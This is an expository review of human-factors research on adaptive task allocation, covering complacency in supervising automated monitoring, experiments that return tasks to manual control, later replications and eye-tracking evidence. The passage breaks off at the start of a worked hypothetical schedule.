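# Returning automated tasks to manual control: adaptive task allocation as a remedy for poor monitoring

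## Why people miss failures in automated tasks, and the idea of handing tasks back

Adaptive task allocation means changing how work is divided between a person and a machine while the work is going on. Engineers proposed it in the 1970s, and psychologists later took it up as a possible remedy for people's tendency to miss failures in the machines they supervise. This tendency appears in a laboratory flight simulation where an operator manually keeps a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumps fuel between tanks, while a computer monitors four engine gauges and corrects any that go out of range. The computer occasionally misses a fault. The operator usually misses it too, despite knowing that this can happen, having instructions to catch whatever the computer misses, and having the gauges in plain view on the same screen.

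Researchers call this complacency, which here means checking an automated task less often than it needs, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. The word carries more blame in aviation, where the coding manual for NASA's incident-reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In the experiments, researchers measured the detection rate, which is the share of automation failures that the operator notices and reports within a time limit. They did not measure self-satisfaction.

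The proposed remedy is to return an automated task to the operator's manual control for a while. Under static automation, by contrast, the same tasks stay automated throughout. In adaptive automation, the system changes which tasks are automated, or how far, during the work; in adaptable automation, the operator makes those changes. The early papers often used "adaptive" for both, so a title from around 1990 doesn't reliably show whether the system or the operator made the changes.

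### The task battery and the 1993 experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one piece of software, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB). Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, presented it as a set of desktop tasks that resemble what aircrew do in flight but require no pilot training. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe its four tasks, which run at the same time. In tracking, the operator uses a joystick to hold a wandering circle in the middle of a grid. In fuel management, the operator keeps two draining tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, some of which fail. In system monitoring, the operator watches for lights or gauges that signal a fault, and in communications, the operator retunes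 a radio on spoken instructions. The original software could automate tracking and fuel management but not system monitoring, which made it hard to study how people supervise automated monitoring. Psychologists at the Catholic University of America therefore modified it, keeping the three visual tasks and making it possible to automate each of them.

Using this version, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. Participants always did the tracking and fuel management manually, while the computer did the system monitoring. An earlier account of the work, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes what 24 adults saw on the screen. The pointer on each gauge normally wobbled around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times in every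 ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the centre. If the computer caught the fault, a red warning light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the matching key.

The experimenters also varied how many faults the computer caught. For some people it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, for others 9 of the 16, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels from block to block.

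People who watched the gauges themselves, while also doing tracking and fuel-management tasks, detected over 75% of the malfunctions, but people who backed up a computer watching the gauges detected only about 32% of the ones it missed. This loss in detection was visible after about 20 minutes. The figures appear in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme. The 32% figure is for static automation of constant reliability. When reliability alternated, Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection rose above 80% after the fourth block.

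The rarity of failures does not explain much about why people miss them, at least within the range tested, because people whose computer missed seven faults per block did no better than people whose computer missed two. The experimenters' own explanation drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device on first meeting it and stops revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. This would explain why the alternating group monitored better, since its computer's reliability kept changing and gave people no chance to form a fixed view. The group's better monitoring did not come with worse tracking or fuel management.

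Having other work to do also contributes to missed failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when system monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The problem appears when people also need their hands and eyes for something else, which is usually why a task is automated in the first place, so the dullness of watching a machine does not fully explain it.

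One could fairly object to calling any of this complacency. Before the sessions, the experimenters told people that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should therefore concentrate on tracking and fuel, though they still had to supervise the computer. Someone who glanced at the gauges only occasionally was partly following instructions. This somewhat weakens complacency as an explanation for the drop from 75% to 32%, but much less as an explanation for the difference between constant and alternating reliability, because everyone heard the same instructions. The software also recorded key presses, so a missed fault suggests but does not prove that the operator did not look.

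Automation can improve overall performance even when the operator's detection rate is low. Rough arithmetic on averages shows how. The better computer caught 14 of 16 faults, and an operator who detected 32% of the other two would bring the total to nearly 15, compared with about 12 for a person working by hand. With the poorer computer, the pair would catch about 11, slightly fewer than the person alone. A good automated monitor with an inattentive supervisor can therefore beat an attentive human on ordinary faults but still leave little protection against the faults it misses. The experimenters tested the extreme case by shutting the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant reliability then improved, but they did not reach the level of those who had worked with alternating reliability.

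Trained pilots did somewhat better than nonpilots in a comparison of 8 pilots with 12 nonpilots, which Morrison also includes, but both groups declined in the same way under automation. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions under manual control and about 55% under automation. Eight pilots are too few to say much about the size of the drop, but its direction fits the wider literature. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

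### From Rouse's queues to the Navy's cockpits

The idea of moving tasks back and forth is older than these findings and grew out of a different concern. In the mid-1970s William Rouse, at the University of Illinois, was studying people who had several tasks to do at once and a computer that could do some of them. *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* considered whether responsibility should be allocated statically or dynamically, using the detection and correction of failures as the example. *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations* (Rouse, 1977) then proposed that human and computer should have overlapping responsibilities, and modelled the arrangement with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In such a model, events that need attention arrive like customers at a counter, where the person serves them one at a time and the computer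 is a second server.

In the model, the allocation problem is deciding when the computer should take on some of the person's decisions. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed a threshold rule. The computer would act as a backup, taking on decisions when the person's workload became excessive and returning them when it became acceptable again. Rouse recalled in 1988 that pilots' comments on adaptive allocation in 1974 and 1975 had ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", though by 1987 he found them positive, if still conservative.

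During the 1980s, researchers began to document how automation affected the people left in charge of it, which added a second argument for flexible allocation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. McDaniel (1988) pointed out a similar difficulty in fighter aircraft. A pilot who continuously watches an automated function can step in about one second after it fails, but a pilot who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds because he must first work out what has happened. In some situations, that delay is long enough to lose the aircraft. If the function is critical and not perfectly reliable, the pilot therefore has to keep watching it, and automating it frees none of his attention.

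The US Navy took up both strands in a research programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, which produced the collection that Morrison edited. The programme aimed to establish, from evidence about human performance, how designers should use adaptive automation in tactical aircraft. In a founding report written in 1990, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) suggested that many of automation's known problems, such as pilots losing track of what the system was doing or losing their manual skills, might arise because the automation was static. They presented this as a proposal, and wrote that design guidelines still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and on opinions drawn from experience with earlier systems. The programme's experiments followed within a couple of years and included the first test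 of a single ten-minute return to manual control.

### What should start a change of control

Any scheme of this kind needs a trigger, meaning the rule or measurement that starts a change of control. Parasuraman and colleagues described four kinds:

- Critical events: control changes when something specified in advance happens in the mission, such as the start of an attack run.
- Measured performance: control changes when the operator's results, or the mental workload inferred from them, cross a limit. (Mental workload is the demand that the work places on a person's limited capacity to attend, decide and act.)
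- Bodily signals: the system estimates the operator's state from recordings such as heart rate or the electrical activity of the brain.
- Models of the operator: control changes when a theory predicts that people will do badly, whatever this particular person is doing.

### Relief and re-engagement

The same report gives the goal of adaptive automation as holding workload around a level that is "neither too low nor too high". The phrase is sensible, but it joins two aims that call for opposite actions. One is relief: an overloaded operator needs the machine to take more. That was the problem Chu and Rouse set out to solve. The other is re-engagement: an operator who has lost touch with an automated task needs the machine to give some of it back. Writers have often offered adaptive automation as an answer to both at once. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on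 Adaptive Automation*, for instance, presents it as a response to the problems of long manual control and of static automation alike, with fatigue, high workload and loss of situation awareness in a single list. (Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing, what it means and what will happen next.)

Evidence for one aim doesn't necessarily support the other. If pilots track a target better when a computer manages the fuel, that is evidence of relief, but they might still not notice the computer mismanaging the fuel. The setting also affects which aim matters more. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that boredom and very low workload, which researchers had reported in automated airliners, might be less of a problem in most military flying. Fighter pilots are more likely to have too much to do.

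The 1993 experiment suggests that operators don't divide neatly into overloaded ones who need relief and idle ones who need re-engagement, so a single measure of workload may not be enough to decide whether to automate a task or hand it back. The people who missed gauge faults were busy with two manual tasks, while people who only had to watch the gauges missed few. For the busy operators, a system designed to provide relief would leave the gauges with the computer and perhaps automate the fuel task too. A system designed to re-engage them would give them the gauges as a third manual task. This would make their job harder until the computer took the gauges back, so much of the case for doing it depends on whether they monitor the gauges better afterwards.

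## The experiments with a single ten-minute return to manual control

The Navy programme's main test of re-engagement came from the Catholic University laboratory that had measured the drop in detection under static automation. It tested whether people who take an automated task back for ten minutes supervise the computer better once it resumes. Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues explained the reasoning in a paper in Morrison's collection. In one earlier experiment, tasks had switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes without harming performance. In the static-automation experiment, people had missed about two-thirds of the faults the computer let through. The team therefore expected a return to manual control to improve monitoring, and expected the improvement to last for some time into the next automated period.

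Such lasting improvement is a carry-over benefit, and it was the only potentially surprising part of the prediction. Psychologists already had evidence that people monitor a system better when they control it themselves than when they watch it run. Hilburn and colleagues cite Wickens and Kessel (1981) for this, and they treat better detection during the manual period itself as unremarkable.

A short account of the experiment appeared in Morrison's collection in 1993. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) published the full account in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

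### Nine blocks, with a change in the fifth

In the 1993 account, 18 people without pilot training worked through three 30-minute sessions of the flight simulation, which makes nine ten-minute blocks. As before, they did the tracking and fuel management by hand and backed up an unreliable computer on the engine gauges. What separated the groups was block 5, in the middle of the second session:

- In the control group, the computer kept the gauges for all nine blocks.
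- In the model-based group, everyone took over the gauges for block 5.
- In the performance-based group, a person took over the gauges for block 5 only if that person's detection rate up to then fell short of a criterion, which Hilburn and colleagues give as 57%.

People who had taken over the gauges received a warning before the computer resumed. The computer then monitored the gauges for everyone in blocks 6 to 9.

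In the second group, the "model" in "model-based" was only the expectation, drawn from the earlier experiment, that people would be monitoring badly by that point. Everyone in the group therefore took over the gauges at the same scheduled time, even if they had caught every fault so far.

Hilburn and colleagues describe a longer experiment, with four sessions and twelve blocks, but nine blocks is more likely to be right. The 1993 account and the 1996 paper both have three sessions, and Hilburn and colleagues describe a nine-block follow-up that used the "basic design" of this experiment. The preceding experiment on static automation did have twelve blocks, so they may have taken that number from there by mistake. They could also be summarising a separate run. Under either count, block 5 falls in the middle of the second session, so the comparison between block 6 and the blocks before the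 return to manual control still holds. The count has more effect on how long the researchers followed the benefit, which was 40 minutes if there were nine blocks and 70 if there were twelve. It also affects how much evidence there is. The three publications probably describe one experiment with nonpilots, not three that confirm each other.

### Detection before and after the return

In the first four blocks, the three groups detected an average of about 35% of the failures that the computer missed, with no significant difference between the groups. After the manual block, when the computer was monitoring the gauges again, the two adaptive groups averaged about 62%. Hilburn and colleagues report that in block 6 alone, the adaptive groups detected about 60% and the control group about 30%. In the 1996 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also found that both adaptive groups detected significantly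 more failures than the control group in the blocks after the return to manual control.

Ten minutes of manual work therefore came close to doubling the detection rate. Detection still fell short of the level under manual monitoring, which was above 75% in the earlier experiment. On those figures, the return to manual control recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The same laboratory had also seen detection rise above 80% without such a return, in people whose computer alternated between good and poor reliability. This comparison is between different participants, and nobody would deliberately make a real automated monitor erratic, but it suggests that there are other ways to keep people watching.

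According to both 1993 papers, the advantage faded, but it is hard to tell how quickly because their numbers don't fit together well. If the adaptive groups caught 60% in block 6 and then declined, their average over blocks 6 to 9 should be below 60%, yet the reported average is 62%. Rounding could hide a small decline but hardly a large one. The gap might instead have narrowed because the control group improved, though Hilburn and colleagues compare the change to the poor monitoring seen before the return, which implies that the adaptive groups got worse. The two papers may also summarise somewhat different data. The improvement after the return is well documented, but a designer could not tell from these figures whether it lasts 20 minutes or an hour.

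### From percentages to missed faults

Judging safety from a detection rate requires knowing how many failures occurred. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment with static automation, the better computer missed two faults in each block and the poorer one missed seven. The single-return experiment used the same task and may have used the seven-failure schedule, since its 57% criterion equals four out of seven. This is a guess, so the table below applies the reported rates to both schedules. The counts are illustrative averages.

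| Period and group | Detection rate | If the computer misses 2 per block | If the computer misses 7 per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1–4, all groups | 35% | 0.7 caught, 1.3 missed | 2.5 caught, 4.5 missed |
| Block 6, control group | 30% | 0.6 caught, 1.4 missed | 2.1 caught, 4.9 missed |
| Block 6, adaptive groups | 60% | 1.2 caught, 0.8 missed | 4.2 caught, 2.8 missed |
| Blocks 6–9, adaptive groups | 62% | 1.2 caught, 0.8 missed | 4.3 caught, 2.7 missed |

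The return to manual control helps the operator catch about two more faults every ten minutes with the poorer computer, and about one more every twenty minutes with the better one. After the return, the operator still misses more than a third of the faults that the computer misses.

Returning to manual control also has a drawback, because for ten minutes a person does a job that the computer may do better. On the earlier figures, a person working by hand catches about 12 of the 16 faults in a block. That is slightly more than the poorer computer and its inattentive supervisor catch together, so replacing that computer for a block doesn't reduce the number of faults caught, even before counting the later improvement. The better computer and its supervisor catch about 14.7, so 2.7 more faults are missed during the manual block, and the later improvement adds only about half a fault per block.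 At that rate, it would take about five blocks to make up for the missed faults. The experiment followed people for four, and the benefit was already fading during that time.

The general rule is simple enough to write down. Let *r* be the share of faults that the computer catches, *m* the share that a person catches by hand, and *d*₀ and *d*₁ the operator's detection rates for the computer's misses without and with a previous return. The number of later blocks needed to break even is

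(*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*₀ − *m*) ÷ ((1 − *r*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀)).

The top line is the loss during the return to manual control, as a share of all faults, and the bottom line is the gain in each later block. As the computer gets better, the loss grows and the gain shrinks. For a computer that catches 99% of faults, with the other rates unchanged, breaking even would take about 90 blocks, or 15 hours.

The weak point of this calculation is that it treats all faults as equally bad. The faults that a good automatic monitor misses may be the strange and dangerous ones, and catching one of those could be worth missing several routine ones that cause little harm. A designer could also leave the computer running in the background while the operator does the task by hand, and have it alert the operator if a fault goes unnoticed for a few seconds. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, and people who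 knew about the backup might try less hard. Still, the calculation shows why the result can't be applied directly to highly reliable equipment, which people are most inclined to stop watching.

### The test with experienced pilots

The researchers also tested the return to manual control with experienced pilots, recruited with help from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. One group monitored the gauges manually in block 5, while the other had static automation throughout. The two groups performed alike in blocks 1 to 4. After block 5, the group that had monitored manually detected significantly more automation failures than the other. Pilots detected more failures overall than nonpilots had.

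This makes it less likely that the effect merely reflects novices learning an unfamiliar job, since pilots have long practice in watching instruments. They were still new to this particular simulation, however, and a desktop display with four fluctuating pointers is very different from a cockpit. The test is encouraging support for the main result, but it is hard to judge how strong that support is because the 1993 account does not give the number of pilots.

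### Weaknesses of the design

The groups were small, with six people in each if the 18 participants were divided evenly among the three conditions. A difference as large as 60% against 30% can show up clearly with so few people, but its size remains uncertain, and one or two unusual participants can shift a group's average substantially. The 1996 paper refers to "control groups", while the 1993 account has only one for the nonpilots, so the published data may include more than the original 18 people. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, later found better detection during manual periods but no carry-over benefit, which gives some reason for caution.

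Failures were also far more common than in any equipment that people would agree to use. If the schedule resembled the earlier one, the computer missed a fault every minute and a half at one setting and every five minutes at the other. An operator who starts paying attention again after the return soon meets a failure, and catching it may encourage further checking. With one failure a month, the operator would find nothing for a long time and might stop paying close attention before a failure occurred. The earlier experiment found no difference between two and seven misses per block, but it didn't test much rarer failures. To learn whether a return helps with a rare failure, researchers would need many more participants, each of whom meets perhaps one failure at an unpredictable time after the return.

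The warning before re-automation also makes the result harder to interpret. People were told that the computer was about to take over the gauges, and they already knew that it made mistakes, so the warning may have reminded them to keep an eye on it. The control group had no change of control and so received no comparable message. The improvement in block 6 could therefore come partly from the manual work and partly from the warning. For practical purposes, the warning can be considered part of the treatment, because any sensible system would warn its operator before taking a task back.

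A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group that did something else for ten minutes. The control group simply carried on. The adaptive groups had a break from supervising the computer, a change of activity, more practice at spotting faults and a strong hint that the gauges mattered. That hint could be important. If the researchers again told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, handing them the gauges partly reversed the instruction. Several cheap alternatives might then have worked just as well:

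- ten minutes of rest in the middle of the second session;
- ten minutes on a different task of similar difficulty;
- a message on the screen asking the operator to check the gauges more often.

A little evidence suggests that rest is not the whole explanation. The first 40 minutes included the change from the first session to the second, and average detection over that period stayed low. But a pause between sessions, if participants had one, may have been too short or come at the wrong time to substitute for a proper rest condition. The experiment was also not designed to distinguish between the reasons why manual work in particular might help. For someone deciding whether to install such a scheme, the most useful missing comparison is probably with a reminder, which takes almost no effort and leaves the computer in charge of a job it may do well.

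The 1993 account also gives detection rates without reporting false alarms, meaning key presses when no fault was present. A person who becomes quicker to press will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, which take time and attention in a real cockpit. The account does not give tracking and fuel results for the blocks after the return either. Participants had to divide their attention among three tasks, so some of the extra attention to the gauges may have come at the expense of the other two. The missing results would help show whether it did. In the earlier experiment, the people who monitored best did not track or manage fuel any worse, so such a trade is far from inevitable.

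### Whether tailoring to the individual helped

The model-based and performance-based groups improved by about the same amount. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded in 1993 that the choice between the methods might have to depend on other factors, such as how much workload people feel or which method pilots prefer. The experiment can't show that tailoring returns to the individual is pointless, mainly because the two groups received almost the same treatment.

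The criterion was 57% and the average detection rate before the return was about 35%, so most people in the performance-based group must have been below the criterion or close to it. If there were six of them and they averaged 35%, at most three can have reached 57%, and only if the other three averaged 13%. With a more ordinary spread of scores, one or two people would have reached the criterion, or none. Everyone below it took over the gauges for ten minutes in block 5, exactly as the model-based group did. Because the two groups had mostly the same experience, one would expect their results to be similar.

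The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the two methods. Each group had six people. If individual detection rates within each group had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the group's average) of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 26 points in each direction. That is almost as large as the improvement in detection from the return to manual control, which was about 27 points.

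The tailoring was also limited. A person's score determined whether the return took place, but it always came in block 5 and lasted ten minutes. An individually tailored scheme could hand the gauges back after 15 minutes to someone whose monitoring collapses early and wait an hour for someone who stays alert. It could also end the return once detection had recovered. The performance-based group's scheme did neither, so the experiment does not show whether better timing would have helped.

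Hilburn and colleagues ran a follow-up with three groups over nine blocks. The first group always took over the gauges in block 5. People in the second group took over only if their detection had fallen below 57%. In the third group, people below 57% could refuse manual control. Early results again showed better monitoring for several blocks after a brief manual period, with no clear advantage for any group. The analysis was incomplete when they wrote, and the treatments being compared in the first two groups overlapped, as before.

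A fair test of tailoring would need participants who differ in whether they need a return to manual control. Pilots might have suited such a test better than nonpilots. In the comparison under static automation, they detected about 55% of failures, close to the 57% criterion, so a performance-based rule would probably have kept a good number of them on automation and returned the rest to manual control. But the pilot experiment in the 1993 account had only a model-based group and a control group. Researchers could also use yoked controls, in which each participant receives the schedule of switches that another participant's performance produced. Both groups would then have the same number and timing of returns, but only one group's returns would follow its own lapses. If that group monitored no better than the other, the case for measuring individuals would be much weaker.

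Even the model-based group contains useful information, because some of its members must have been monitoring better than others before block 5. But the group average can't show whether the return to manual control helped only the poor monitors or everybody. If it helped only the poor monitors, a performance-based rule could spare the good ones ten minutes of extra work without losing any benefit. If it helped everybody, withholding it from people above 57% would lose part of the benefit.

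The similar results give designers a modest reason to start with the simpler method, a timetable, which doesn't require scoring the operator. The performance-based rule required a record of every fault, which working systems usually lack. The experimenters had scripted the faults in advance, including which ones the computer would miss, so their software could count how many the operator caught. An engine monitor that misses a real fault has no record of it, so it can't lower the operator's score for missing it too.

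## Repeated returns, replications and a failure to replicate

If the benefit of a return to manual control fades, an obvious next step is to repeat the return. The Catholic University group tried this soon after the single-return experiment and described the result in the last chapter of Morrison's collection, which later papers cite as Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993). Nonpilots did the same three tasks as before for twelve ten-minute blocks. A model-based group took over the engine gauges in blocks 5 and 8, while a control group had static automation throughout. Both groups detected few failures in the first four blocks. In the automated blocks after the returns, the model-based group's detection was significantly better than before them.

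The researchers concluded that repeated returns to manual control might eliminate poor monitoring "for an indefinite period of time". They added that designers could base the schedule on the detection rate they needed, since a higher rate would require more frequent returns.

The experiment supports the first idea better than the second. It tested a single schedule, with 20 minutes of automation between the returns and 40 minutes after the last one, so it can't show how the frequency of returns affects detection. It also had no group that took over the gauges in block 5 only, so it is hard to tell how much the second return added. The evidence for "indefinite" covers only the 70 minutes after the first return.

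A designer setting a schedule would also need to know how fast the benefit fades, and the collection is inconsistent on this. In the opening chapter, Morrison and two colleagues describe 40 minutes of automation, ten minutes of manual control and another 40 minutes of automation. They write that detection after the manual period returned to roughly its level at the start of the experiment, then declined at essentially the same rate as before. If so, people would have detected about as many failures in the last 40 minutes as in the first 40. But the averages reported for the single-return experiment were 35% before the return and 62% after it. Morrison and colleagues also mention improved supervision of all three tasks, so they may be summarising other data.

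The two descriptions have very different practical consequences. If a return only restarts the same decline, repeating it every 40 minutes would hold average detection at about 35%, barely above the control group's 30% in block 6. If it lifts detection to 62% for 40 minutes, the same schedule would help much more.

### Shorter returns and no recovery

Lauriann Jones's 2007 dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether shorter and more frequent returns would work. Fifty-four undergraduates used the task battery for four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took over the monitoring task for five minutes after roughly 20 minutes of automation, and the other half had static automation. Each half was divided into three groups of nine, with automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable.

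During the manual periods, people detected significantly more malfunctions and responded faster. The improvement did not last once the computer took over again. The first result was expected, but the second contradicts the main finding of the earlier experiments. An unsympathetic or inexperienced laboratory probably does not explain the contradiction, since Jones's supervisor, Mustapha Mouloua, had helped to run those experiments.

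The results may differ because the returns were shorter. If faults came as often as in the original experiments, five minutes of manual work would include about eight of them, compared with 16 in ten minutes. Perhaps people need more than five minutes to get back into the habit of checking the gauges. However, four five-minute returns add up to the same 20 minutes of manual work as Mouloua and colleagues' two ten-minute returns, so this explanation holds only if the length of each return matters more than the total.

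Timing could also have contributed. Jones's participants took over after about 20 minutes, when monitoring under static automation has only just begun to suffer. The original participants took over after 40 minutes, when poorer monitoring would have left more room for improvement. But Jones's participants also had room to improve, since their detection rose significantly when they took over, and they kept none of that gain afterwards.

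Differences in the computer's reliability explain only part of the failure to replicate. An operator whose computer catches only 30% of faults has good reason to treat the gauges as a manual task all along, so a return to manual control would have little monitoring to restore. At 90%, the computer misses so few faults that detection rates become very noisy. But the 60% condition was close to the original one. Avril (2020), in *Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité*, gives the computer's reliability in the single-return experiment as 56.25%, meaning that it missed seven of the 16 faults in each block.

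Statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size, also matters. Jones had 27 people in each half, compared with about six per group in the original. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the halves would extend about 11 points either way, and Jones would almost certainly have detected a benefit of the original size, about 27 points. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the interval would extend 22 points either way, and the chance of detecting that benefit would be about two in three. Jones could easily have missed a benefit half as large, or one confined to a single level of reliability, where the comparison was between two groups of nine.

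Of these reasons, the length of the returns seems the most plausible, although Jones did not compare different lengths. The original experiments may also have overstated the benefit. With six people in a group, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so the significant differences found in such small experiments tend to be larger than the true difference.

A later experiment from the same circle came closer to repeating the original procedure. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) mainly tested whether the original MATB and its successor, MATB-II, gave comparable results. They also compared flat screens with the older cathode-ray tubes used in earlier studies. Sixty people took part, in five groups. Four groups, one for each combination of software and screen, took over system monitoring midway through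 the experiment. The fifth used the original MATB on a cathode-ray tube and never took over.

The return had no significant effect on monitoring. Mouloua also co-authored this study, so one of the original researchers has now been involved in two failures to find the benefit. This study is the weaker evidence of the two. If the groups were equal in size, the only like-for-like comparison was between two groups of 12. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 17 points either way. A benefit as large as the original would probably have shown up, but a moderate one might not have.

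Stader and colleagues found significant differences in monitoring between the two versions of the software. Comparing groups within an experiment is therefore safer than comparing detection rates from experiments that used different versions, such as 60% in one and 80% in another.

### Where people looked before and after a return

The early experimenters judged monitoring by people's key presses alone. In *Automation Type and Reliability Impact on Visual Automation Monitoring and Human Performance*, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker to record where people looked. Eighty students in Albi, France, worked on an open-source version of the task battery for nine ten-minute sessions. They always did the tracking and fuel management by hand. The computer monitored the gauges and detected 0%, 56.25%, 87.5% or 100% of the faults, depending on the group. In each group, ten students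 took over the gauges on a fixed schedule, in sessions 4 and 7, and the other ten never did.

Avril's doctoral thesis includes a manuscript of the article, which gives the averages for the sessions around each return. The table shows how long the students looked at the gauges, out of 600 seconds, and their detection rate. When the computer was perfectly reliable, there were no faults to detect.

| Computer's reliability | Return | Seconds on gauges: before, during, after | Detection: before, during, after |
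|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | First | 91, 110, 111 | 83%, 94%, 87% |
| 56.25% | Second | 114, 112, 113 | 97%, 97%, 99% |
| 87.5% | First | 74, 113, 80 | 50%, 79%, 70% |
| 87.5% | Second | 73, 111, 75 | 70%, 82%, 65% |
| 100% | First | 49, 112, 58 | – |
| 100% | Second | 40, 114, 56 | – |

Students spent about 112 seconds per session looking at the gauges when they did the job by hand. They kept looking that much after handing the gauges back to the least reliable computer, but most of the increase from manual control disappeared at once when they handed them back to the perfectly reliable one.

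The 87.5% group is harder to interpret. Avril and colleagues found no significant drop in looking between the manual session and the automated session after it, and took this as a sign that the effect of manual work had lasted. That inference is weak with ten people in a group. On average, looking rose by about 40 seconds during the first return and fell by 33 afterwards, so most of the gain was lost. The drop varied too much between individuals to reach significance.

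Detection in the same group rose from 50% before the first return to 70% after it. The computer missed only two faults per session, so the ten students together faced 20 failures each session, and the rise meant they caught 14 instead of ten, only four more. After the second return, they caught 13. By the last session, the students who had taken over twice detected 65% of failures, while those who had never taken over detected 75%.

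At 56.25% reliability, the results favour returning the task to manual control. The students who had taken over ended with a detection rate of 94%, against 73% for those who had not. They had also led by 78% to 68% in the first session, before anyone had taken over, so perhaps half of the final gap was there from the start. Still, this condition is the closest to the original experiment, and both gaze and detection differed in the direction the original researchers would have predicted.

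The returns also had little decline in detection to reverse. Among students who never took over, average detection rose slightly over the 90 minutes, from 68% to 73% with the less reliable computer and from 65% to 75% with the more reliable one. In the 1993 experiment on static automation, by contrast, people detected only about a third of the failures. The instructions may explain some of the difference. The 1993 participants were told to concentrate on tracking and fuel, whereas Avril and colleagues told theirs to do all three tasks as quickly and accurately as possible. They also stopped everyone after sessions 3 and 6 to ask how much they trusted the automation, which may have reminded people that it could fail.

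The group whose computer caught nothing provides an unplanned test of such a reminder. Because the computer never helped, these students did almost the same work in the "automated" sessions as in the manual ones. Yet when the word "MANUAL" appeared above the gauges in session 4, the time they spent looking at them rose significantly, from 73 to 89 seconds, and it was 92 seconds in the next session. Some of this rise is probably a general trend, since students with the same useless computer and no returns also looked more as time went on. The second return made no difference. Still, the result is compatible with the suspicion that part of the benefit of a return comes from telling people that they are responsible for the gauges.

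Avril and colleagues also found no significant differences in reported workload. This is mildly reassuring, but the students rated their workload after sessions 3, 6 and 9, which were all automated, so nobody rated a manual session right after doing it. Among students who never took over, those whose trust in the computer grew tended to look at the gauges less (a correlation of −0.47). There was no such link among students who did take over.

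### Two minutes of flying before an engine failure

These experiments all used versions of the same desktop task. Lyu, Li and Lee, in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots’ Flight Control Performance* (2023), tested the idea in a simulator of a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. They recruited 26 students from three Hong Kong universities, whom they call student pilots, and let them practise until they could handle a normal flight and common problems. Each student then made two flights between Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The autopilot flew the whole cruise on one flight, while on the other the student had to take over for two minutes at the 10- and 30-minute marks. Half the students had the takeovers on their first flight and the rest on their second. On both flights the engine shut down after 42 minutes, and the student had to bring the aircraft down while keeping it as level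 as possible.

The students did this better on the flight with takeovers. The aircraft's average roll (sideways tilt) was 6.4 degrees, compared with 9.2 after an uninterrupted autopilot cruise. Both roll and pitch (the angle of the nose up or down) also fluctuated about half as much. Average pitch was slightly but not significantly lower. Ten minutes of automated flight separated the second takeover from the engine failure, so the benefit lasted at least that long.

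This is a different benefit from the one Jones failed to find. Lyu and colleagues measured how well people flew after an engine shutdown, which is hard to miss in a single-engine aircraft, not whether they noticed a fault the automation had missed. Four minutes of hand-flying may simply have been useful practice for students new to the simulator, and an airline pilot with thousands of hours might gain much less from it.

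The eye-tracking results have more to do with monitoring. Lyu and colleagues had usable recordings from 21 students and compared the parts of the cruise in which the autopilot was flying. Students glanced at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, an average of 139 times on the flight with takeovers and 61 times on the other flight. On the flight with takeovers, they also checked the altimeter about twice as often and looked out of the window less.

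The students did not know whether or when they would have to take over. After the first request, they had reason to expect another, and watching the instruments was a sensible way to prepare. A scheme that keeps people attentive in this way could still be useful, but the benefit would come from the possibility of another takeover. Someone who knew that no more takeovers were coming might soon stop checking. Lyu and colleagues' results also make it harder to believe that Jones's five-minute returns were too short to affect attention at all, since two minutes were apparently enough here.

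A direct test would repeat the original experiment with several times as many people, vary the length of the return to manual control and follow everyone for at least an hour afterwards. No such experiment seems to have been published. The evidence so far suggests that carry-over can happen, most visibly when the automation fails often, but that nobody can count on it or say how long it lasts.

### A hypothetical schedule

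A worked example shows how much depends on those unknowns. The numbers below are assumptions, loosely based on the original experiments, and not estimates for any real system. Suppose that:

- under manual control, the operator detects 75% of faults;
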